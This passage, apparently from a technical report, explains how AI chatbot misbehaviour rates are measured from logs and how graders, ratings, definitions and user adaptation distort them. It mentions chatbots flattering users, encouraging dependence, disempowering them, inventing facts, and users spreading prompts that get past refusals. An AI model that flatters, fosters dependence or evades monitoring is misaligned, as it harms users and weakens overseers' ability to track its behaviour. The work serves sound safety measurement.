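A developer can also accidentally change which conversations are logged. Williams and colleagues excluded attachments because their software could not yet process them, so fixing the software would add a new kind of conversation to the log. They also warn that privacy updates could change which data are available. A developer can continue its old series by reporting the rate for the old selection of traffic alongside the rate for the new one. It can also count the conversations it isn't allowed to read. If the share of temporary chats doubles in the month of a release, the logged rates before and after the release may not be comparable.

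Some studies apply another filter before grading. To save money, *Who's in Charge?* used a small model to discard conversations that were unlikely to be relevant, which left 110,233 of about 1.5 million for the more expensive grader. In a check on 5,000 conversations, the small model discarded 11.7% of those that the full grader rated as having moderate or severe disempowerment potential. It also removed conversations in which the user showed malicious intent, on the grounds that Claude should not empower such users. Removing them makes sense in a study of disempowerment, but in a study of hateful text it would exclude many of the failures.

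### Ratings as a collider

The long-run trend in *Who's in Charge?* comes only from conversations that users rated. A rating is a collider, meaning that it has several causes, so if one reason for rating becomes less common, the others make up a larger share of the ratings. In an invented example, users rate 10% of conversations with a basic failure such as broken code, 4% of disempowering conversations and 1% of the rest. If basic failures become less common, disempowering conversations make up a larger share of the rated ones, even if their share of all conversations stays the same.

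| | All conversations, before | Rated, before | All conversations, after | Rated, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic failure | 100,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 2,000 |
| Disempowering | 10,000 | 400 | 10,000 | 400 |
| Everything else | 890,000 | 8,900 | 970,000 | 9,700 |
| Disempowering share | 1.0% | 2.1% | 1.0% | 3.3% |

The share of rated conversations that are disempowering rises by 60%, even though the model has only become better at code. Fewer basic failures could have contributed to the rise in Claude's logs in the same way.

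A developer could correct for this by dividing the number of rated conversations that are disempowering by the number of all conversations, which gives 400 per million in both periods. The correction requires only a monthly count of all conversations, which a company can keep after deleting the text. It fails if users become more or less willing to rate disempowering conversations.

Users gave a thumbs up to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential more often than to conversations in general. A log of complaints would therefore underrepresent these conversations, and probably also other misbehaviour that users enjoy, such as flattery.

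The image-sharing site Pinterest measures how common policy-violating content is without relying on user complaints. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how the site takes a daily sample from everything users viewed and has a language model label the sampled items. Pinterest samples popular and risky items more heavily, then weights each item in inverse proportion to its chance of selection. It can do this because it sets those chances itself, whereas nobody knows the chance that a given user will press a thumbs-up button. The measured rates correlate only weakly with confirmed user reports.

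### How grading errors change a rate

A grader's sensitivity is the share of bad responses that it flags, and its specificity is the share of acceptable responses that it correctly leaves alone. Together they determine the observed rate:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

The table starts with a true rate of 100 per 100,000 and then makes one change at a time.

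| | True rate | Sensitivity | Specificity | Correct flags | False alarms | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 0.8 | 0.9995 | 80 | 50 | 130 |
| The model improves | 50 | 0.8 | 0.9995 | 40 | 50 | 90 |
| The grader misses more | 100 | 0.4 | 0.9995 | 40 | 50 | 90 |
| The grader raises fewer false alarms | 100 | 0.8 | 0.9999 | 80 | 10 | 90 |

The observed rate falls from 130 to 90 in all three cases, so you can't tell from the totals alone which change happened. When the model improves, the true rate halves but the observed rate falls by only 31%.

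A grader with a specificity of 99.95% wrongly flags 50 of every 100,000 responses that break no rule, a higher rate than many of those developers want to measure. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of items break a rule and the grader wrongly flags 0.1% of the others, about half of all flags are false. Pinterest therefore designs its grading prompts to produce as few false alarms as possible while keeping sensitivity above a minimum.

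A very low observed rate is evidence that the grader has high specificity. Williams and colleagues' grader flagged extremist content in only 0.8 of every 100,000 GPT-5.2 responses, so it can hardly have raised more than a few false alarms per 100,000. The low rate is not evidence of high sensitivity, because a grader that missed most extremist content would also produce a low rate.

### The Rogan-Gladen correction

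If the developer knows how often its grader errs, it can work backwards to the true rate. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the method in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out the algebra for language models. Write θ for the true rate, p for the observed rate, s for sensitivity and c for specificity. Collecting the terms in θ gives

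p = θs + (1 − θ)(1 − c) = θ(s + c − 1) + (1 − c)

and solving for θ gives

θ = (p + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

With s = 0.8 and c = 0.9995, the correction turns an observed rate of 130 into 100 and an observed rate of 90 into 50. The 50 is correct if the model improved. But if the true rate stayed at 100 and the grader's sensitivity fell to 0.4 without anyone noticing, the correction would still return 50. The developer therefore has to measure s and c again for each period or model it compares.

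To measure them, people label a set of responses and compare their labels with the grader's. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance of the corrected rate as

[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² · c(1 − c)/m₀ + θ² · s(1 − s)/m₁ ] / (s + c − 1)²

where n is the number of responses the grader labelled, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of acceptable and bad responses that people labelled. They tested the method on votes from Chatbot Arena, where the human preferences are known. Their 95% confidence intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials, depending on the model, but the intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

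Rare misbehaviour is much harder to measure. Suppose the grader labels 200,000 responses, and people label 200 bad responses and 1,000 acceptable ones. A corrected rate of 100 per 100,000 has a standard error of about 89 per 100,000, nearly all of it from uncertainty about specificity. If people labelled 100,000 acceptable responses instead of 1,000, the standard error would fall to 14. But they could get the same precision without a grader by labelling about 52,000 responses chosen at random.

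Correcting measured rates with small sets of human labels can produce impossible results. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) studies how often language models recommend items that are missing from a catalogue. For one catalogue, the specificity estimate rested on three labelled examples, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a grader that made three errors on 94 negative examples, a false-alarm rate of 3.2%, and set the corrected rate to zero whenever the observed rate was lower than that. The most common misbehaviour that Williams and colleagues measured in GPT-5.4, inventing facts, occurred in only 0.32% of responses, so a grader checked on so few examples would be no use for any of their categories.

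It is much cheaper to have people read only the responses that the grader flagged. In the example, the grader flags 260 of 200,000 responses, and people would find that 160 of those are really bad, which is 80 per 100,000 responses. Dividing by the grader's sensitivity of 0.8 gives the true rate of 100 per 100,000, with a standard error of about 9 if the sensitivity estimate comes from 200 bad responses. The developer has to repeat this reading in every period because the share of flags that are correct changes with the true rate. In the example, this share falls from 62% to 44% when the model improves. Lee and colleagues show that corrections that apply the share from one dataset to another become biased when the true rate changes, while the Rogan-Gladen correction stays unbiased if the grader's sensitivity and specificity are unchanged.

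Sensitivity is still hard to measure, because only about one in 5,000 unflagged responses is a failure that the grader missed. The developer also can't measure it on failures that the grader itself found, because its sensitivity on those would appear to be 100%.

Correcting a grader's errors often saves no human work. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) had eight models grade one another's answers to questions with known solutions. They calculated whether correcting each grader would take fewer human labels than having people check a random sample of answers. Correction would take fewer labels in 6 of the 56 pairings of grader and graded model on MMLU-Pro, a set of text questions, and in none on MMMU-Pro, whose questions include images. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but correcting its grades would take four times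 as many human labels as checking the answers directly. These results are somewhat optimistic because they leave out the work of finding enough right and wrong answers to label.

### Graders that are better at judging one model than another

Training can also change how easily a grader can recognise a model's misbehaviour. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) compared two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on biology questions with known answers. Both graders were much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones when the answers came from Gemma 3.

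| Gemma 3's lead in accuracy (percentage points) | Mistral Large as grader | Gemma 4 as grader |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| No correction | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Rogan-Gladen, same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| PPI++ | +14.9 | +13.7 |

Correcting with the same error rates for both models gave far worse estimates than not correcting at all, and the confidence intervals excluded the true difference. The correction divides by s + c − 1, so it magnifies any mismatch when that number is small. With separate error rates, the intervals no longer excluded the true difference, but they were too wide to be useful, running from about −64 to +53 points with Mistral Large as the grader.

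PPI++ starts from human labels of each model's own answers and uses the grader only to adjust for chance differences between the labelled answers and the rest:

estimate = human average + λ · (grader's average on all answers − grader's average on the labelled answers)

The analyst chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible, so a poor grader gets little weight. PPI++ ranked the right one first here but overestimated its lead.

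Fiedler recommends reporting s + c − 1 for each model, and the difference between the two values with its confidence interval. A developer that compares old and new weights should therefore have people label responses from both. Correcting the results with shared error rates can be misleading even when no difference in the grader's accuracy between the models is detected. On maths questions, the two models were almost tied and no such difference was detected, but this correction still put Gemma 3 behind by 8.9 points with one grader and 5.7 with the other.

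A grader's accuracy can also depend on the conversation. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, had people read test conversations with an ordering agent for a Singapore coffee brand. The agent's automatic quality check had caught 2 of 9 recurring problems in one batch of conversations and none of 23 defects in another. The numbers are small, but the language model behind the check was better at recognising errors visible in a single reply, such as an answer in the wrong language, than errors that depended on earlier messages, such as losing track of what was in the cart. If a chatbot's users began having longer conversations, a grader with this weakness would miss more failures, and the observed rate could fall for that reason alone.

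In this case the main problem was how the software decided whether a conversation passed, not the language model. The model wrote 125 notes about suspected bugs across 220 conversations, but the software based its verdicts only on technical breakdowns and a few fixed rules, so every conversation passed. No correction can recover the true failure rate from such a check, because it gives the same result however many failures there are.

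### How well graders match people

All of these corrections treat human labels as the truth, but people disagree. In OpenAI's study of sensitive conversations, clinicians agreed on 71% to 77% of responses. If each response has a correct verdict and clinicians make mistakes independently and equally often, 74% agreement means each clinician is right about 85% of the time. A majority vote of three would then be right about 94% of the time. Pinterest compares its grader with a majority vote of three people for each item. Voting helps less when people share a misconception.

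*Who's in Charge?* reports that its Claude grader matched the human label exactly 74% of the time and came within one severity level 96% of the time. The exact match rate matters more for the trend, which counts moderate and severe cases, because an error of one level can turn a mild case into a moderate one. The test was also small, with only 350 ratings of 50 English conversations, all made by one person. Because the researchers deliberately included many severe cases to have enough to check, the agreement figures can't be used to estimate how many false alarms the grader raises in ordinary traffic.

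A grader can look more accurate than it is if the people checking it see its verdicts before they label. The labelling form in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* displayed the grader's verdict, which the researchers acknowledge draws people towards agreeing with it. The grader made 8 false alarms and 16 misses, which partly cancelled, so the overall failure rate was only 4 percentage points too low. This cancellation may not last, because when a model improves, misses fall along with failures but false alarms remain.

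An accurate replay forecast is only weak evidence that the grader is accurate. Williams and colleagues used the same graders on replayed and real responses, so a kind of failure that the graders miss in both would not show up as forecast error. When grading misaligned behaviour, the graders also read the model's private reasoning. Withholding it did not clearly worsen the WildChat forecasts overall (p = 0.115), but the graders need it to identify invented facts. A developer that stopped showing the reasoning to its grader should expect the measured rate of invented facts to change immediately.

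### Changes of definition

OpenAI warns that later measurements may not be directly comparable with earlier ones because its taxonomies, the detailed guides to good and bad responses, change. Grading the old log again under the new taxonomy solves this. Suppose the old taxonomy gave a rate of 120 per 100,000 in spring and the new one gives 80 in autumn. If the spring log has a rate of 90 under the new taxonomy, the change in taxonomy accounts for 30 of the fall of 40. Only the other 10 can come from the responses or the choice of conversations.

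The developer can also grade the autumn log under the old instructions. If that gives 105, the new instructions account for 25 of the fall instead of 30. The two answers can differ for the same reason that the split between new weights and a new prompt mix can depend on the order of calculation.

Regrading is possible only if the old conversations still exist. Anthropic could apply one grader to more than a year of Claude conversations because it had kept the rated ones, but rated conversations are not a random sample of all conversations. A developer that deletes its logs after a month can instead run the old and new graders on the same responses for a few weeks before switching. If the new grader flags three quarters as many responses as the old one, multiplying the older rates by 0.75 makes the series roughly comparable. This assumes the ratio would have been the same in earlier months,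 which is doubtful if the kinds of misbehaviour have changed.

An update to the language model behind the grader can also change the labels, even if the instructions stay the same. Grading a fixed set of human-labelled responses every month would reveal such a change. Pinterest monitors its grader against human labels, and when a rate moves unexpectedly, it reruns the labelling on the same sampled items. It also sends the flags that most influence the result to experts. If the grader caused the change, Pinterest remeasures the grader's error rates and corrects the figures for the affected days. Otherwise it normally reports uncorrected rates, but applies the Rogan-Gladen correction when false alarms reach about a tenth of the measured rate. In the example with an observed rate of 130, false alarms make up 38% of that rate.

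### Harm that depends on the user

Even a perfect grader can't detect harm that depends on facts outside the transcript. If Claude writes a message that ends a relationship, the conversation can look the same whether the message expresses what the user wants or something the user will regret. This is why *Who's in Charge?* measures only the potential for disempowerment. The researchers did find signs in 0.048% of conversations that users had adopted false beliefs, and in 0.018% that they had acted against their own values. They think these figures are likely underestimates, because people who regret following the chatbot's advice may never return to say so.

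Intent can matter in the same way. A tenant and a burglar may use the same words to ask how a lock works. If the share of burglars doubled, the misbehaviour rate would stay the same, but the chatbot could help with twice as many burglaries.

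## Users who change in response to the model

When a chatbot refuses a request, the user may reword it, give up or try another company's product. In each case, the model's reply affects which prompts it receives later, and those prompts affect its later replies. A causal graph can show this feedback without a loop by using separate nodes for each point in time.

A moment can be one turn, one conversation or one week of the whole service, and each choice shows a different kind of feedback.

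| Time step | Path from one reply to a later one |
|---|---|
| Next turn | Reply → user's next message → next reply |
| Next conversation | Reply → what the user has learned or come to want → new prompts → new replies |
| Next week | This week's replies → who uses the service next week → their prompts → replies |

On each path, later prompts mediate the release's effect on the misbehaviour rate, so the part of the effect that passes through them is included in the total effect but not in the training effect.

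Adding dates to the graph makes it much larger, and the analyst observes each week's user base only once. She can learn from past weeks only by assuming that the same rule connects each week to the next. For example, she might assume that a refusal drives away the same share of users in May as in March.

### The next turn

When a chatbot repeats a refusal word for word, the user tends to escalate or stop, according to *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026). These two reactions have opposite effects on the number of bad responses. If a user who wants hateful text stops once they get it, and tries again with probability r after each refusal, they make 1 / (1 − r(1 − c)) attempts on average, where c is the probability that each attempt succeeds.

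| | Attempts that succeed | Refused users who try again | Total attempts | Bad responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 10% | 50% | 1,818 | 182 |
| New model, users equally persistent | 5% | 50% | 1,905 | 95 |
| New model, users more persistent | 5% | 80% | 4,167 | 208 |

Replaying the old attempts on the new model would show half as many failures in both of the last two rows. But if the new model's refusals annoy people into trying harder, those people end up with more hateful text than before.

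A model can change the course of a conversation even when the user follows a script. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) tested 17 chatbots in 2,550 conversations with a scripted user who disclosed suicidal thoughts and then declined outside help. The script sent another refusal only if the chatbot had recommended help again, so chatbots that kept recommending help received more refusals. This persistence differed considerably between older and newer versions of OpenAI's models. A new release could therefore change how often such refusals appear in the logs even if the users stayed the same.

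Replaying single replies misses such changes. Williams and colleagues simulated several turns in preliminary experiments, but their forecasts did not meaningfully improve. Users' adaptation within a conversation may have had little effect on the rates they were forecasting, or the simulation may have reproduced it badly.

### Simulated users

A language model that simulates a user can take on a different persona depending on which chatbot it talks to. Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, call this user drift. In their example, a simulated 30-year-old man talks to two health coaches. If one coach uses technical language, the simulator may start to write like a serious athlete, while with the other coach it writes like someone less active. A difference in satisfaction between the two conversations could then come from the simulated users' fitness rather than from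 the coaching.

In a real experiment, people's traits exist before the treatment. A simulator knows only the traits in its instructions, L, and fills in the others, X, after it has seen the treatment, A. The average outcome Y that it produces is

E[Y | A=a, L] = Σₓ E[Y | A=a, X=x, L] · P(X=x | A=a, L)

In a randomised trial, the last term would be P(X=x | L), which is the same for both treatments. The simulated experiment is therefore confounded, even though the researcher assigned the treatments.

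To detect drift, Lin and colleagues asked the simulated users about traits that no conversation should change, such as race and citizenship. For each possible answer, they took the absolute difference between the shares of the two groups giving it, then added these differences and halved the total. If 30% of users in one group and 45% in the other say they are conservative, and the rest say they are not, the gap is 0.15. They found substantial gaps in most of the models they tested, though two of the smaller and older ones showed very little drift when discussing films.

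Adding more traits to the instructions often reduced the gap. Questions about the specific subject of the experiment helped most, while general facts such as income and education sometimes made the drift worse. A developer who simulates several turns with an old and a new model should run the same check. Small samples produce some gap by chance, so she should also compare two runs with the same model.

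### The same user's later prompts

The clearest evidence that a model changes what people type comes from image generators. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 1,893 people to versions of OpenAI's DALL-E and asked them to make at least ten attempts to reproduce a picture. The models had no memory of earlier attempts, so an earlier image could affect a later one only through what the user typed.

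People using DALL-E 3 wrote prompts 24% longer than people using DALL-E 2 did, and their images were closer to the target by 0.0164 on a similarity scale. Running the DALL-E 2 users' prompts on DALL-E 3 produced a gain of 0.0084, or 51% of the total. The other half came from people adapting their prompts to the newer model. The size of that half is uncertain, because its p-value of 0.024 implies a 95% interval from roughly 0.001 to 0.015. The longer prompts gave no detectable benefit on DALL-E 2.

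Replaying old prompts would have missed the second half. The participants were competing for a bonus and had immediate feedback, so most chatbot users probably adapt less. But people trying to get a model to produce forbidden text have a similar incentive and may adapt as much.

Over longer periods, most people's habits appear to change little. Hicke and Tomlinson's *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot from April to September 2024. Individual users' messages became 6% to 10% more complex, and changes across the whole user base were about three times as large. Simple factual lookups fell from 62.4% to 49.2% of all tasks and text generation rose from 6.1% to 11.6%, mainly because new users behaved differently from earlier ones. The study measured broad features such as topic and sentence length, so it could miss a small wording change that gets past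 a refusal. Its averages could also hide users who changed in opposite directions.

A new model may disturb these habits for a while. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, studied 7,955 WildChat users and found that their phrasing of requests settled within three to five sessions. When 246 of them moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, their phrasing became more varied again. But these users chose to switch, and may already have been inclined to experiment. The researchers also compared prompts from before the switch with prompts from after it, and prompts written further apart in time may differ more even without a switch.

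*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) reports an apparently opposite result from the same collection. The diversity of concepts in users' messages dropped suddenly after some new GPT versions and stayed lower. Both results can be true, since each person may vary their wording more while the group raises fewer different ideas. A change in who was using WildChat could also have caused the drop. Hicke and Tomlinson found that the collection contains unusually many heavy users and many automated requests.

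### Performative prediction

Changes in the user base are the slowest of the three kinds of feedback, and there is a mathematical theory of them. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues studied models that change the data they are later applied to in *Performative Prediction* (2020). For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Let θ be the model's parameters, D(θ) the distribution of data that arises when the model is in use, and ℓ(Z; θ) the model's loss on a case Z. The performative risk is

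PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

If the loss is 1 for a flagged response and 0 otherwise, the performative risk is the misbehaviour rate in use. Perdomo and colleagues also define a decoupled risk, the loss of one model on the data that arises under another, which replaying old prefixes estimates.

A model θ\* is a stable point if no other model does better on the data that θ\* itself brings about:

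θ\* minimises E[ℓ(Z; θ)] over θ, with Z drawn from D(θ\*)

Retraining on current data then returns the same model. An optimal model instead has the lowest PR(θ), which accounts for how the data would change if a different model were deployed.

In a small example, a developer chooses a strictness s, the share of harmful requests that the model refuses. Training minimises the penalty h(1 − s)² + 2s², where h is the percentage of requests that are harmful. The first term penalises answering harmful requests, and the second penalises refusing harmless ones, which a stricter model does more often. For a given h, the best choice is s = h/(h + 2). But refusals drive away some of the people with harmful requests, so h = 3 − 2s.

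| Round | Strictness in use | Harmful share of requests | Misbehaviour rate (per 100,000) | Best strictness for these requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3.00% | 3,000 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 1.80% | 720 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 2.05% | 1,080 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 0.51 | 1.99% | 980 | 0.50 |
| Later rounds | 0.50 | 2.00% | 1,000 | 0.50 |

In round 3 the developer relaxes the model because harmful requests have become rarer, and some of the users who left come back. On round 2's requests, the relaxed model would have had a rate of about 950. The training effect therefore accounts for about 230 of the rise of 360 in the rate, and the returning users account for the rest.

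The process settles at a strictness of 0.5, which is stable but not optimal. The penalty is lowest at about 0.54, because a stricter model also keeps more harmful requests away. Retraining on the current requests does not account for this benefit.

Retraining doesn't always settle down. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, gives the condition under which it converges to a single stable point:

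ε < γ/β

Here ε limits how far the data can shift for each unit of change in the model, γ is the minimum upward curvature of the loss, and β limits how abruptly the loss's slope can change. The training loss of a large language model doesn't curve upwards everywhere, so the theorem gives no guarantee for chatbots. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case in which retraining does converge, but to the model with the highest performative risk.

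Perdomo and colleagues also assume that the same model always produces the same data. For a chatbot, this rules out any effect of holidays or news events, and any lasting effect of earlier models. For example, a user who left over a refusal in March may not come back in May, even if the developer restores the old weights.

### Who leaves and who stays

Little is known about how much refusals change a chatbot's user base. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 480 people rate 3,840 replies while imagining a harmless or a malicious reason for the request. Every kind of refusal made people say they were less willing to use the model again. Flat refusals had the largest effect, more than twice that of vague general answers. People reacted worse to refusals when their assigned motive was malicious. If real users behave this way, refusals drive away malicious users faster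 than others and lower the misbehaviour rate. But the participants were playing a role, and people who say they would leave may not do so.

Studies of actual use show that the people who keep using a chatbot are not typical. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI and found that those who used it more intensively at the start were more likely to continue, with an odds ratio of 1.95. At that ratio, if half of one group stayed, about 66% of a group one unit higher on the intensity measure would stay. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), only 14 of the 65 people given a companion chatbot kept using it after the study ended, compared with 40 of the 65 given word games who kept playing them.

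Heavy users also contribute more of the responses in a log. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) describes a trial in which most people used ChatGPT for little more than the required five minutes a day, while a few used it far more. The heaviest tenth of users had most often been assigned an engaging voice and no set task. Heavier use was associated with greater emotional dependence, but the trial did not assign how much people used ChatGPT, so dependence may have led to heavier use. If light users gradually leave and dependent ones stay, the rate of responses that encourage dependence can rise over months even if the model's weights don't change. This could partly explain the gradual rise in Claude's logs.

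### When one user affects another

Users also learn from each other. Someone who finds a prompt that gets past a model's refusals may post it on a forum, where people in both halves of a randomised test will read it. Statisticians call it interference when one person's treatment affects another person's outcome.

Let r_new(q) and r_old(q) be the misbehaviour rates of the two models when a share q of users has the new one. The developer wants to know r_new(1) − r_old(0), the difference between the rate when everyone has the new model and the rate when everyone has the old one. An A/B test with equal groups measures r_new(½) − r_old(½).

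Suppose that only users of the old model discover working prompts, and that these prompts work half as well on the new model.

| Users with the new model | Rate on the old model (per 100,000) | Rate on the new model (per 100,000) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | – |
| Half | 60 | 30 |
| All | – | 20 |

The test shows a reduction of 30, but a full release would achieve 60. The test can also exaggerate the benefit, because people whom the new model refuses may ask friends who still have the old one, which raises the old model's rate.

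A common remedy is to assign whole clusters of connected people to the same version, so that most sharing happens within a cluster. *Network experimentation at scale* (2020) reports a two-week Facebook test of a new way to reply to stories. When Facebook assigned viewers one by one, the measured effect on the people who posted the stories was small and not statistically significant, because their viewers were split between the two versions. Assigning clusters gave a larger estimate. *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Pricing Experiments* (2020) describes an Airbnb experiment on fees, which also found that assigning clusters reduced the bias.

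Clusters are harder to form for a chatbot. *A Method for Measuring Network Effects of One-to-One Communication Features* (2019) points out that many methods require data on who is connected to whom. A chatbot company can't see which of its users read the same forum. It could use whole schools, businesses or language communities as clusters, but it would have far fewer independent units. Airbnb's second experiment was too small to detect interference unless it was extremely severe.

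A company can instead switch everyone between the two models in randomly ordered blocks of time. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (2020) explains that firms do this with whole cities when people in a city affect each other. The method works well if the effects of one block fade before the next begins. Excluding the first day or two of each block from the analysis helps with brief carryover, but a prompt that users discover in one block may keep working for months.

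Randomised groups can also affect each other through training. If a developer trains both models on conversations from both groups during the test, each model learns partly from users' conversations with the other. *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (2023) addresses this problem.

### Where refused users go

Total harm can rise even when one service's misbehaviour rate falls. Suppose a chatbot receives 10,000 harmful requests a week and answers 5% of them, giving 500 bad responses. A new model answers only 4%, and its refusals drive away the people who sent 4,000 of the requests. The chatbot now gives 240 bad responses to the remaining 6,000 requests. If all 4,000 lost requests go to a competitor that answers 10% of them, the competitor adds 400 bad responses, bringing the total to 640.

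The result depends on how many people give up instead of switching to a competitor. Economists call the share of lost demand that moves to a particular competitor the diversion ratio. In this example, total harm falls if the ratio is below 65% and rises if it is above 65%. The same calculation applies when a company bans a group of users, as Character.AI did with minors.

*Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) gives some evidence of how use shifts between models, based on daily usage on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can access many companies' models. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell, but use of the competing models examined showed no obvious change. Use of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash grew quickly without an obvious drop in use of any comparison model. Four popular apps each used a mix of models.

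Users' loyalty to Claude suggests that few people switch companies when a new model is released, but apps that already use several models can easily send a refused request to another one. The data measure how much text the models processed, not harm, and leave out people who use ChatGPT through its own app. They also show how people respond to better models, which may be weak evidence of how many leave because of a refusal.

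No public study appears to have measured the diversion ratio for refused requests. A developer can estimate how often a competitor's model would answer these requests by sending it similar prompts. But the developer would need surveys or the competitor's data to find out how many of its former users switched to that model.
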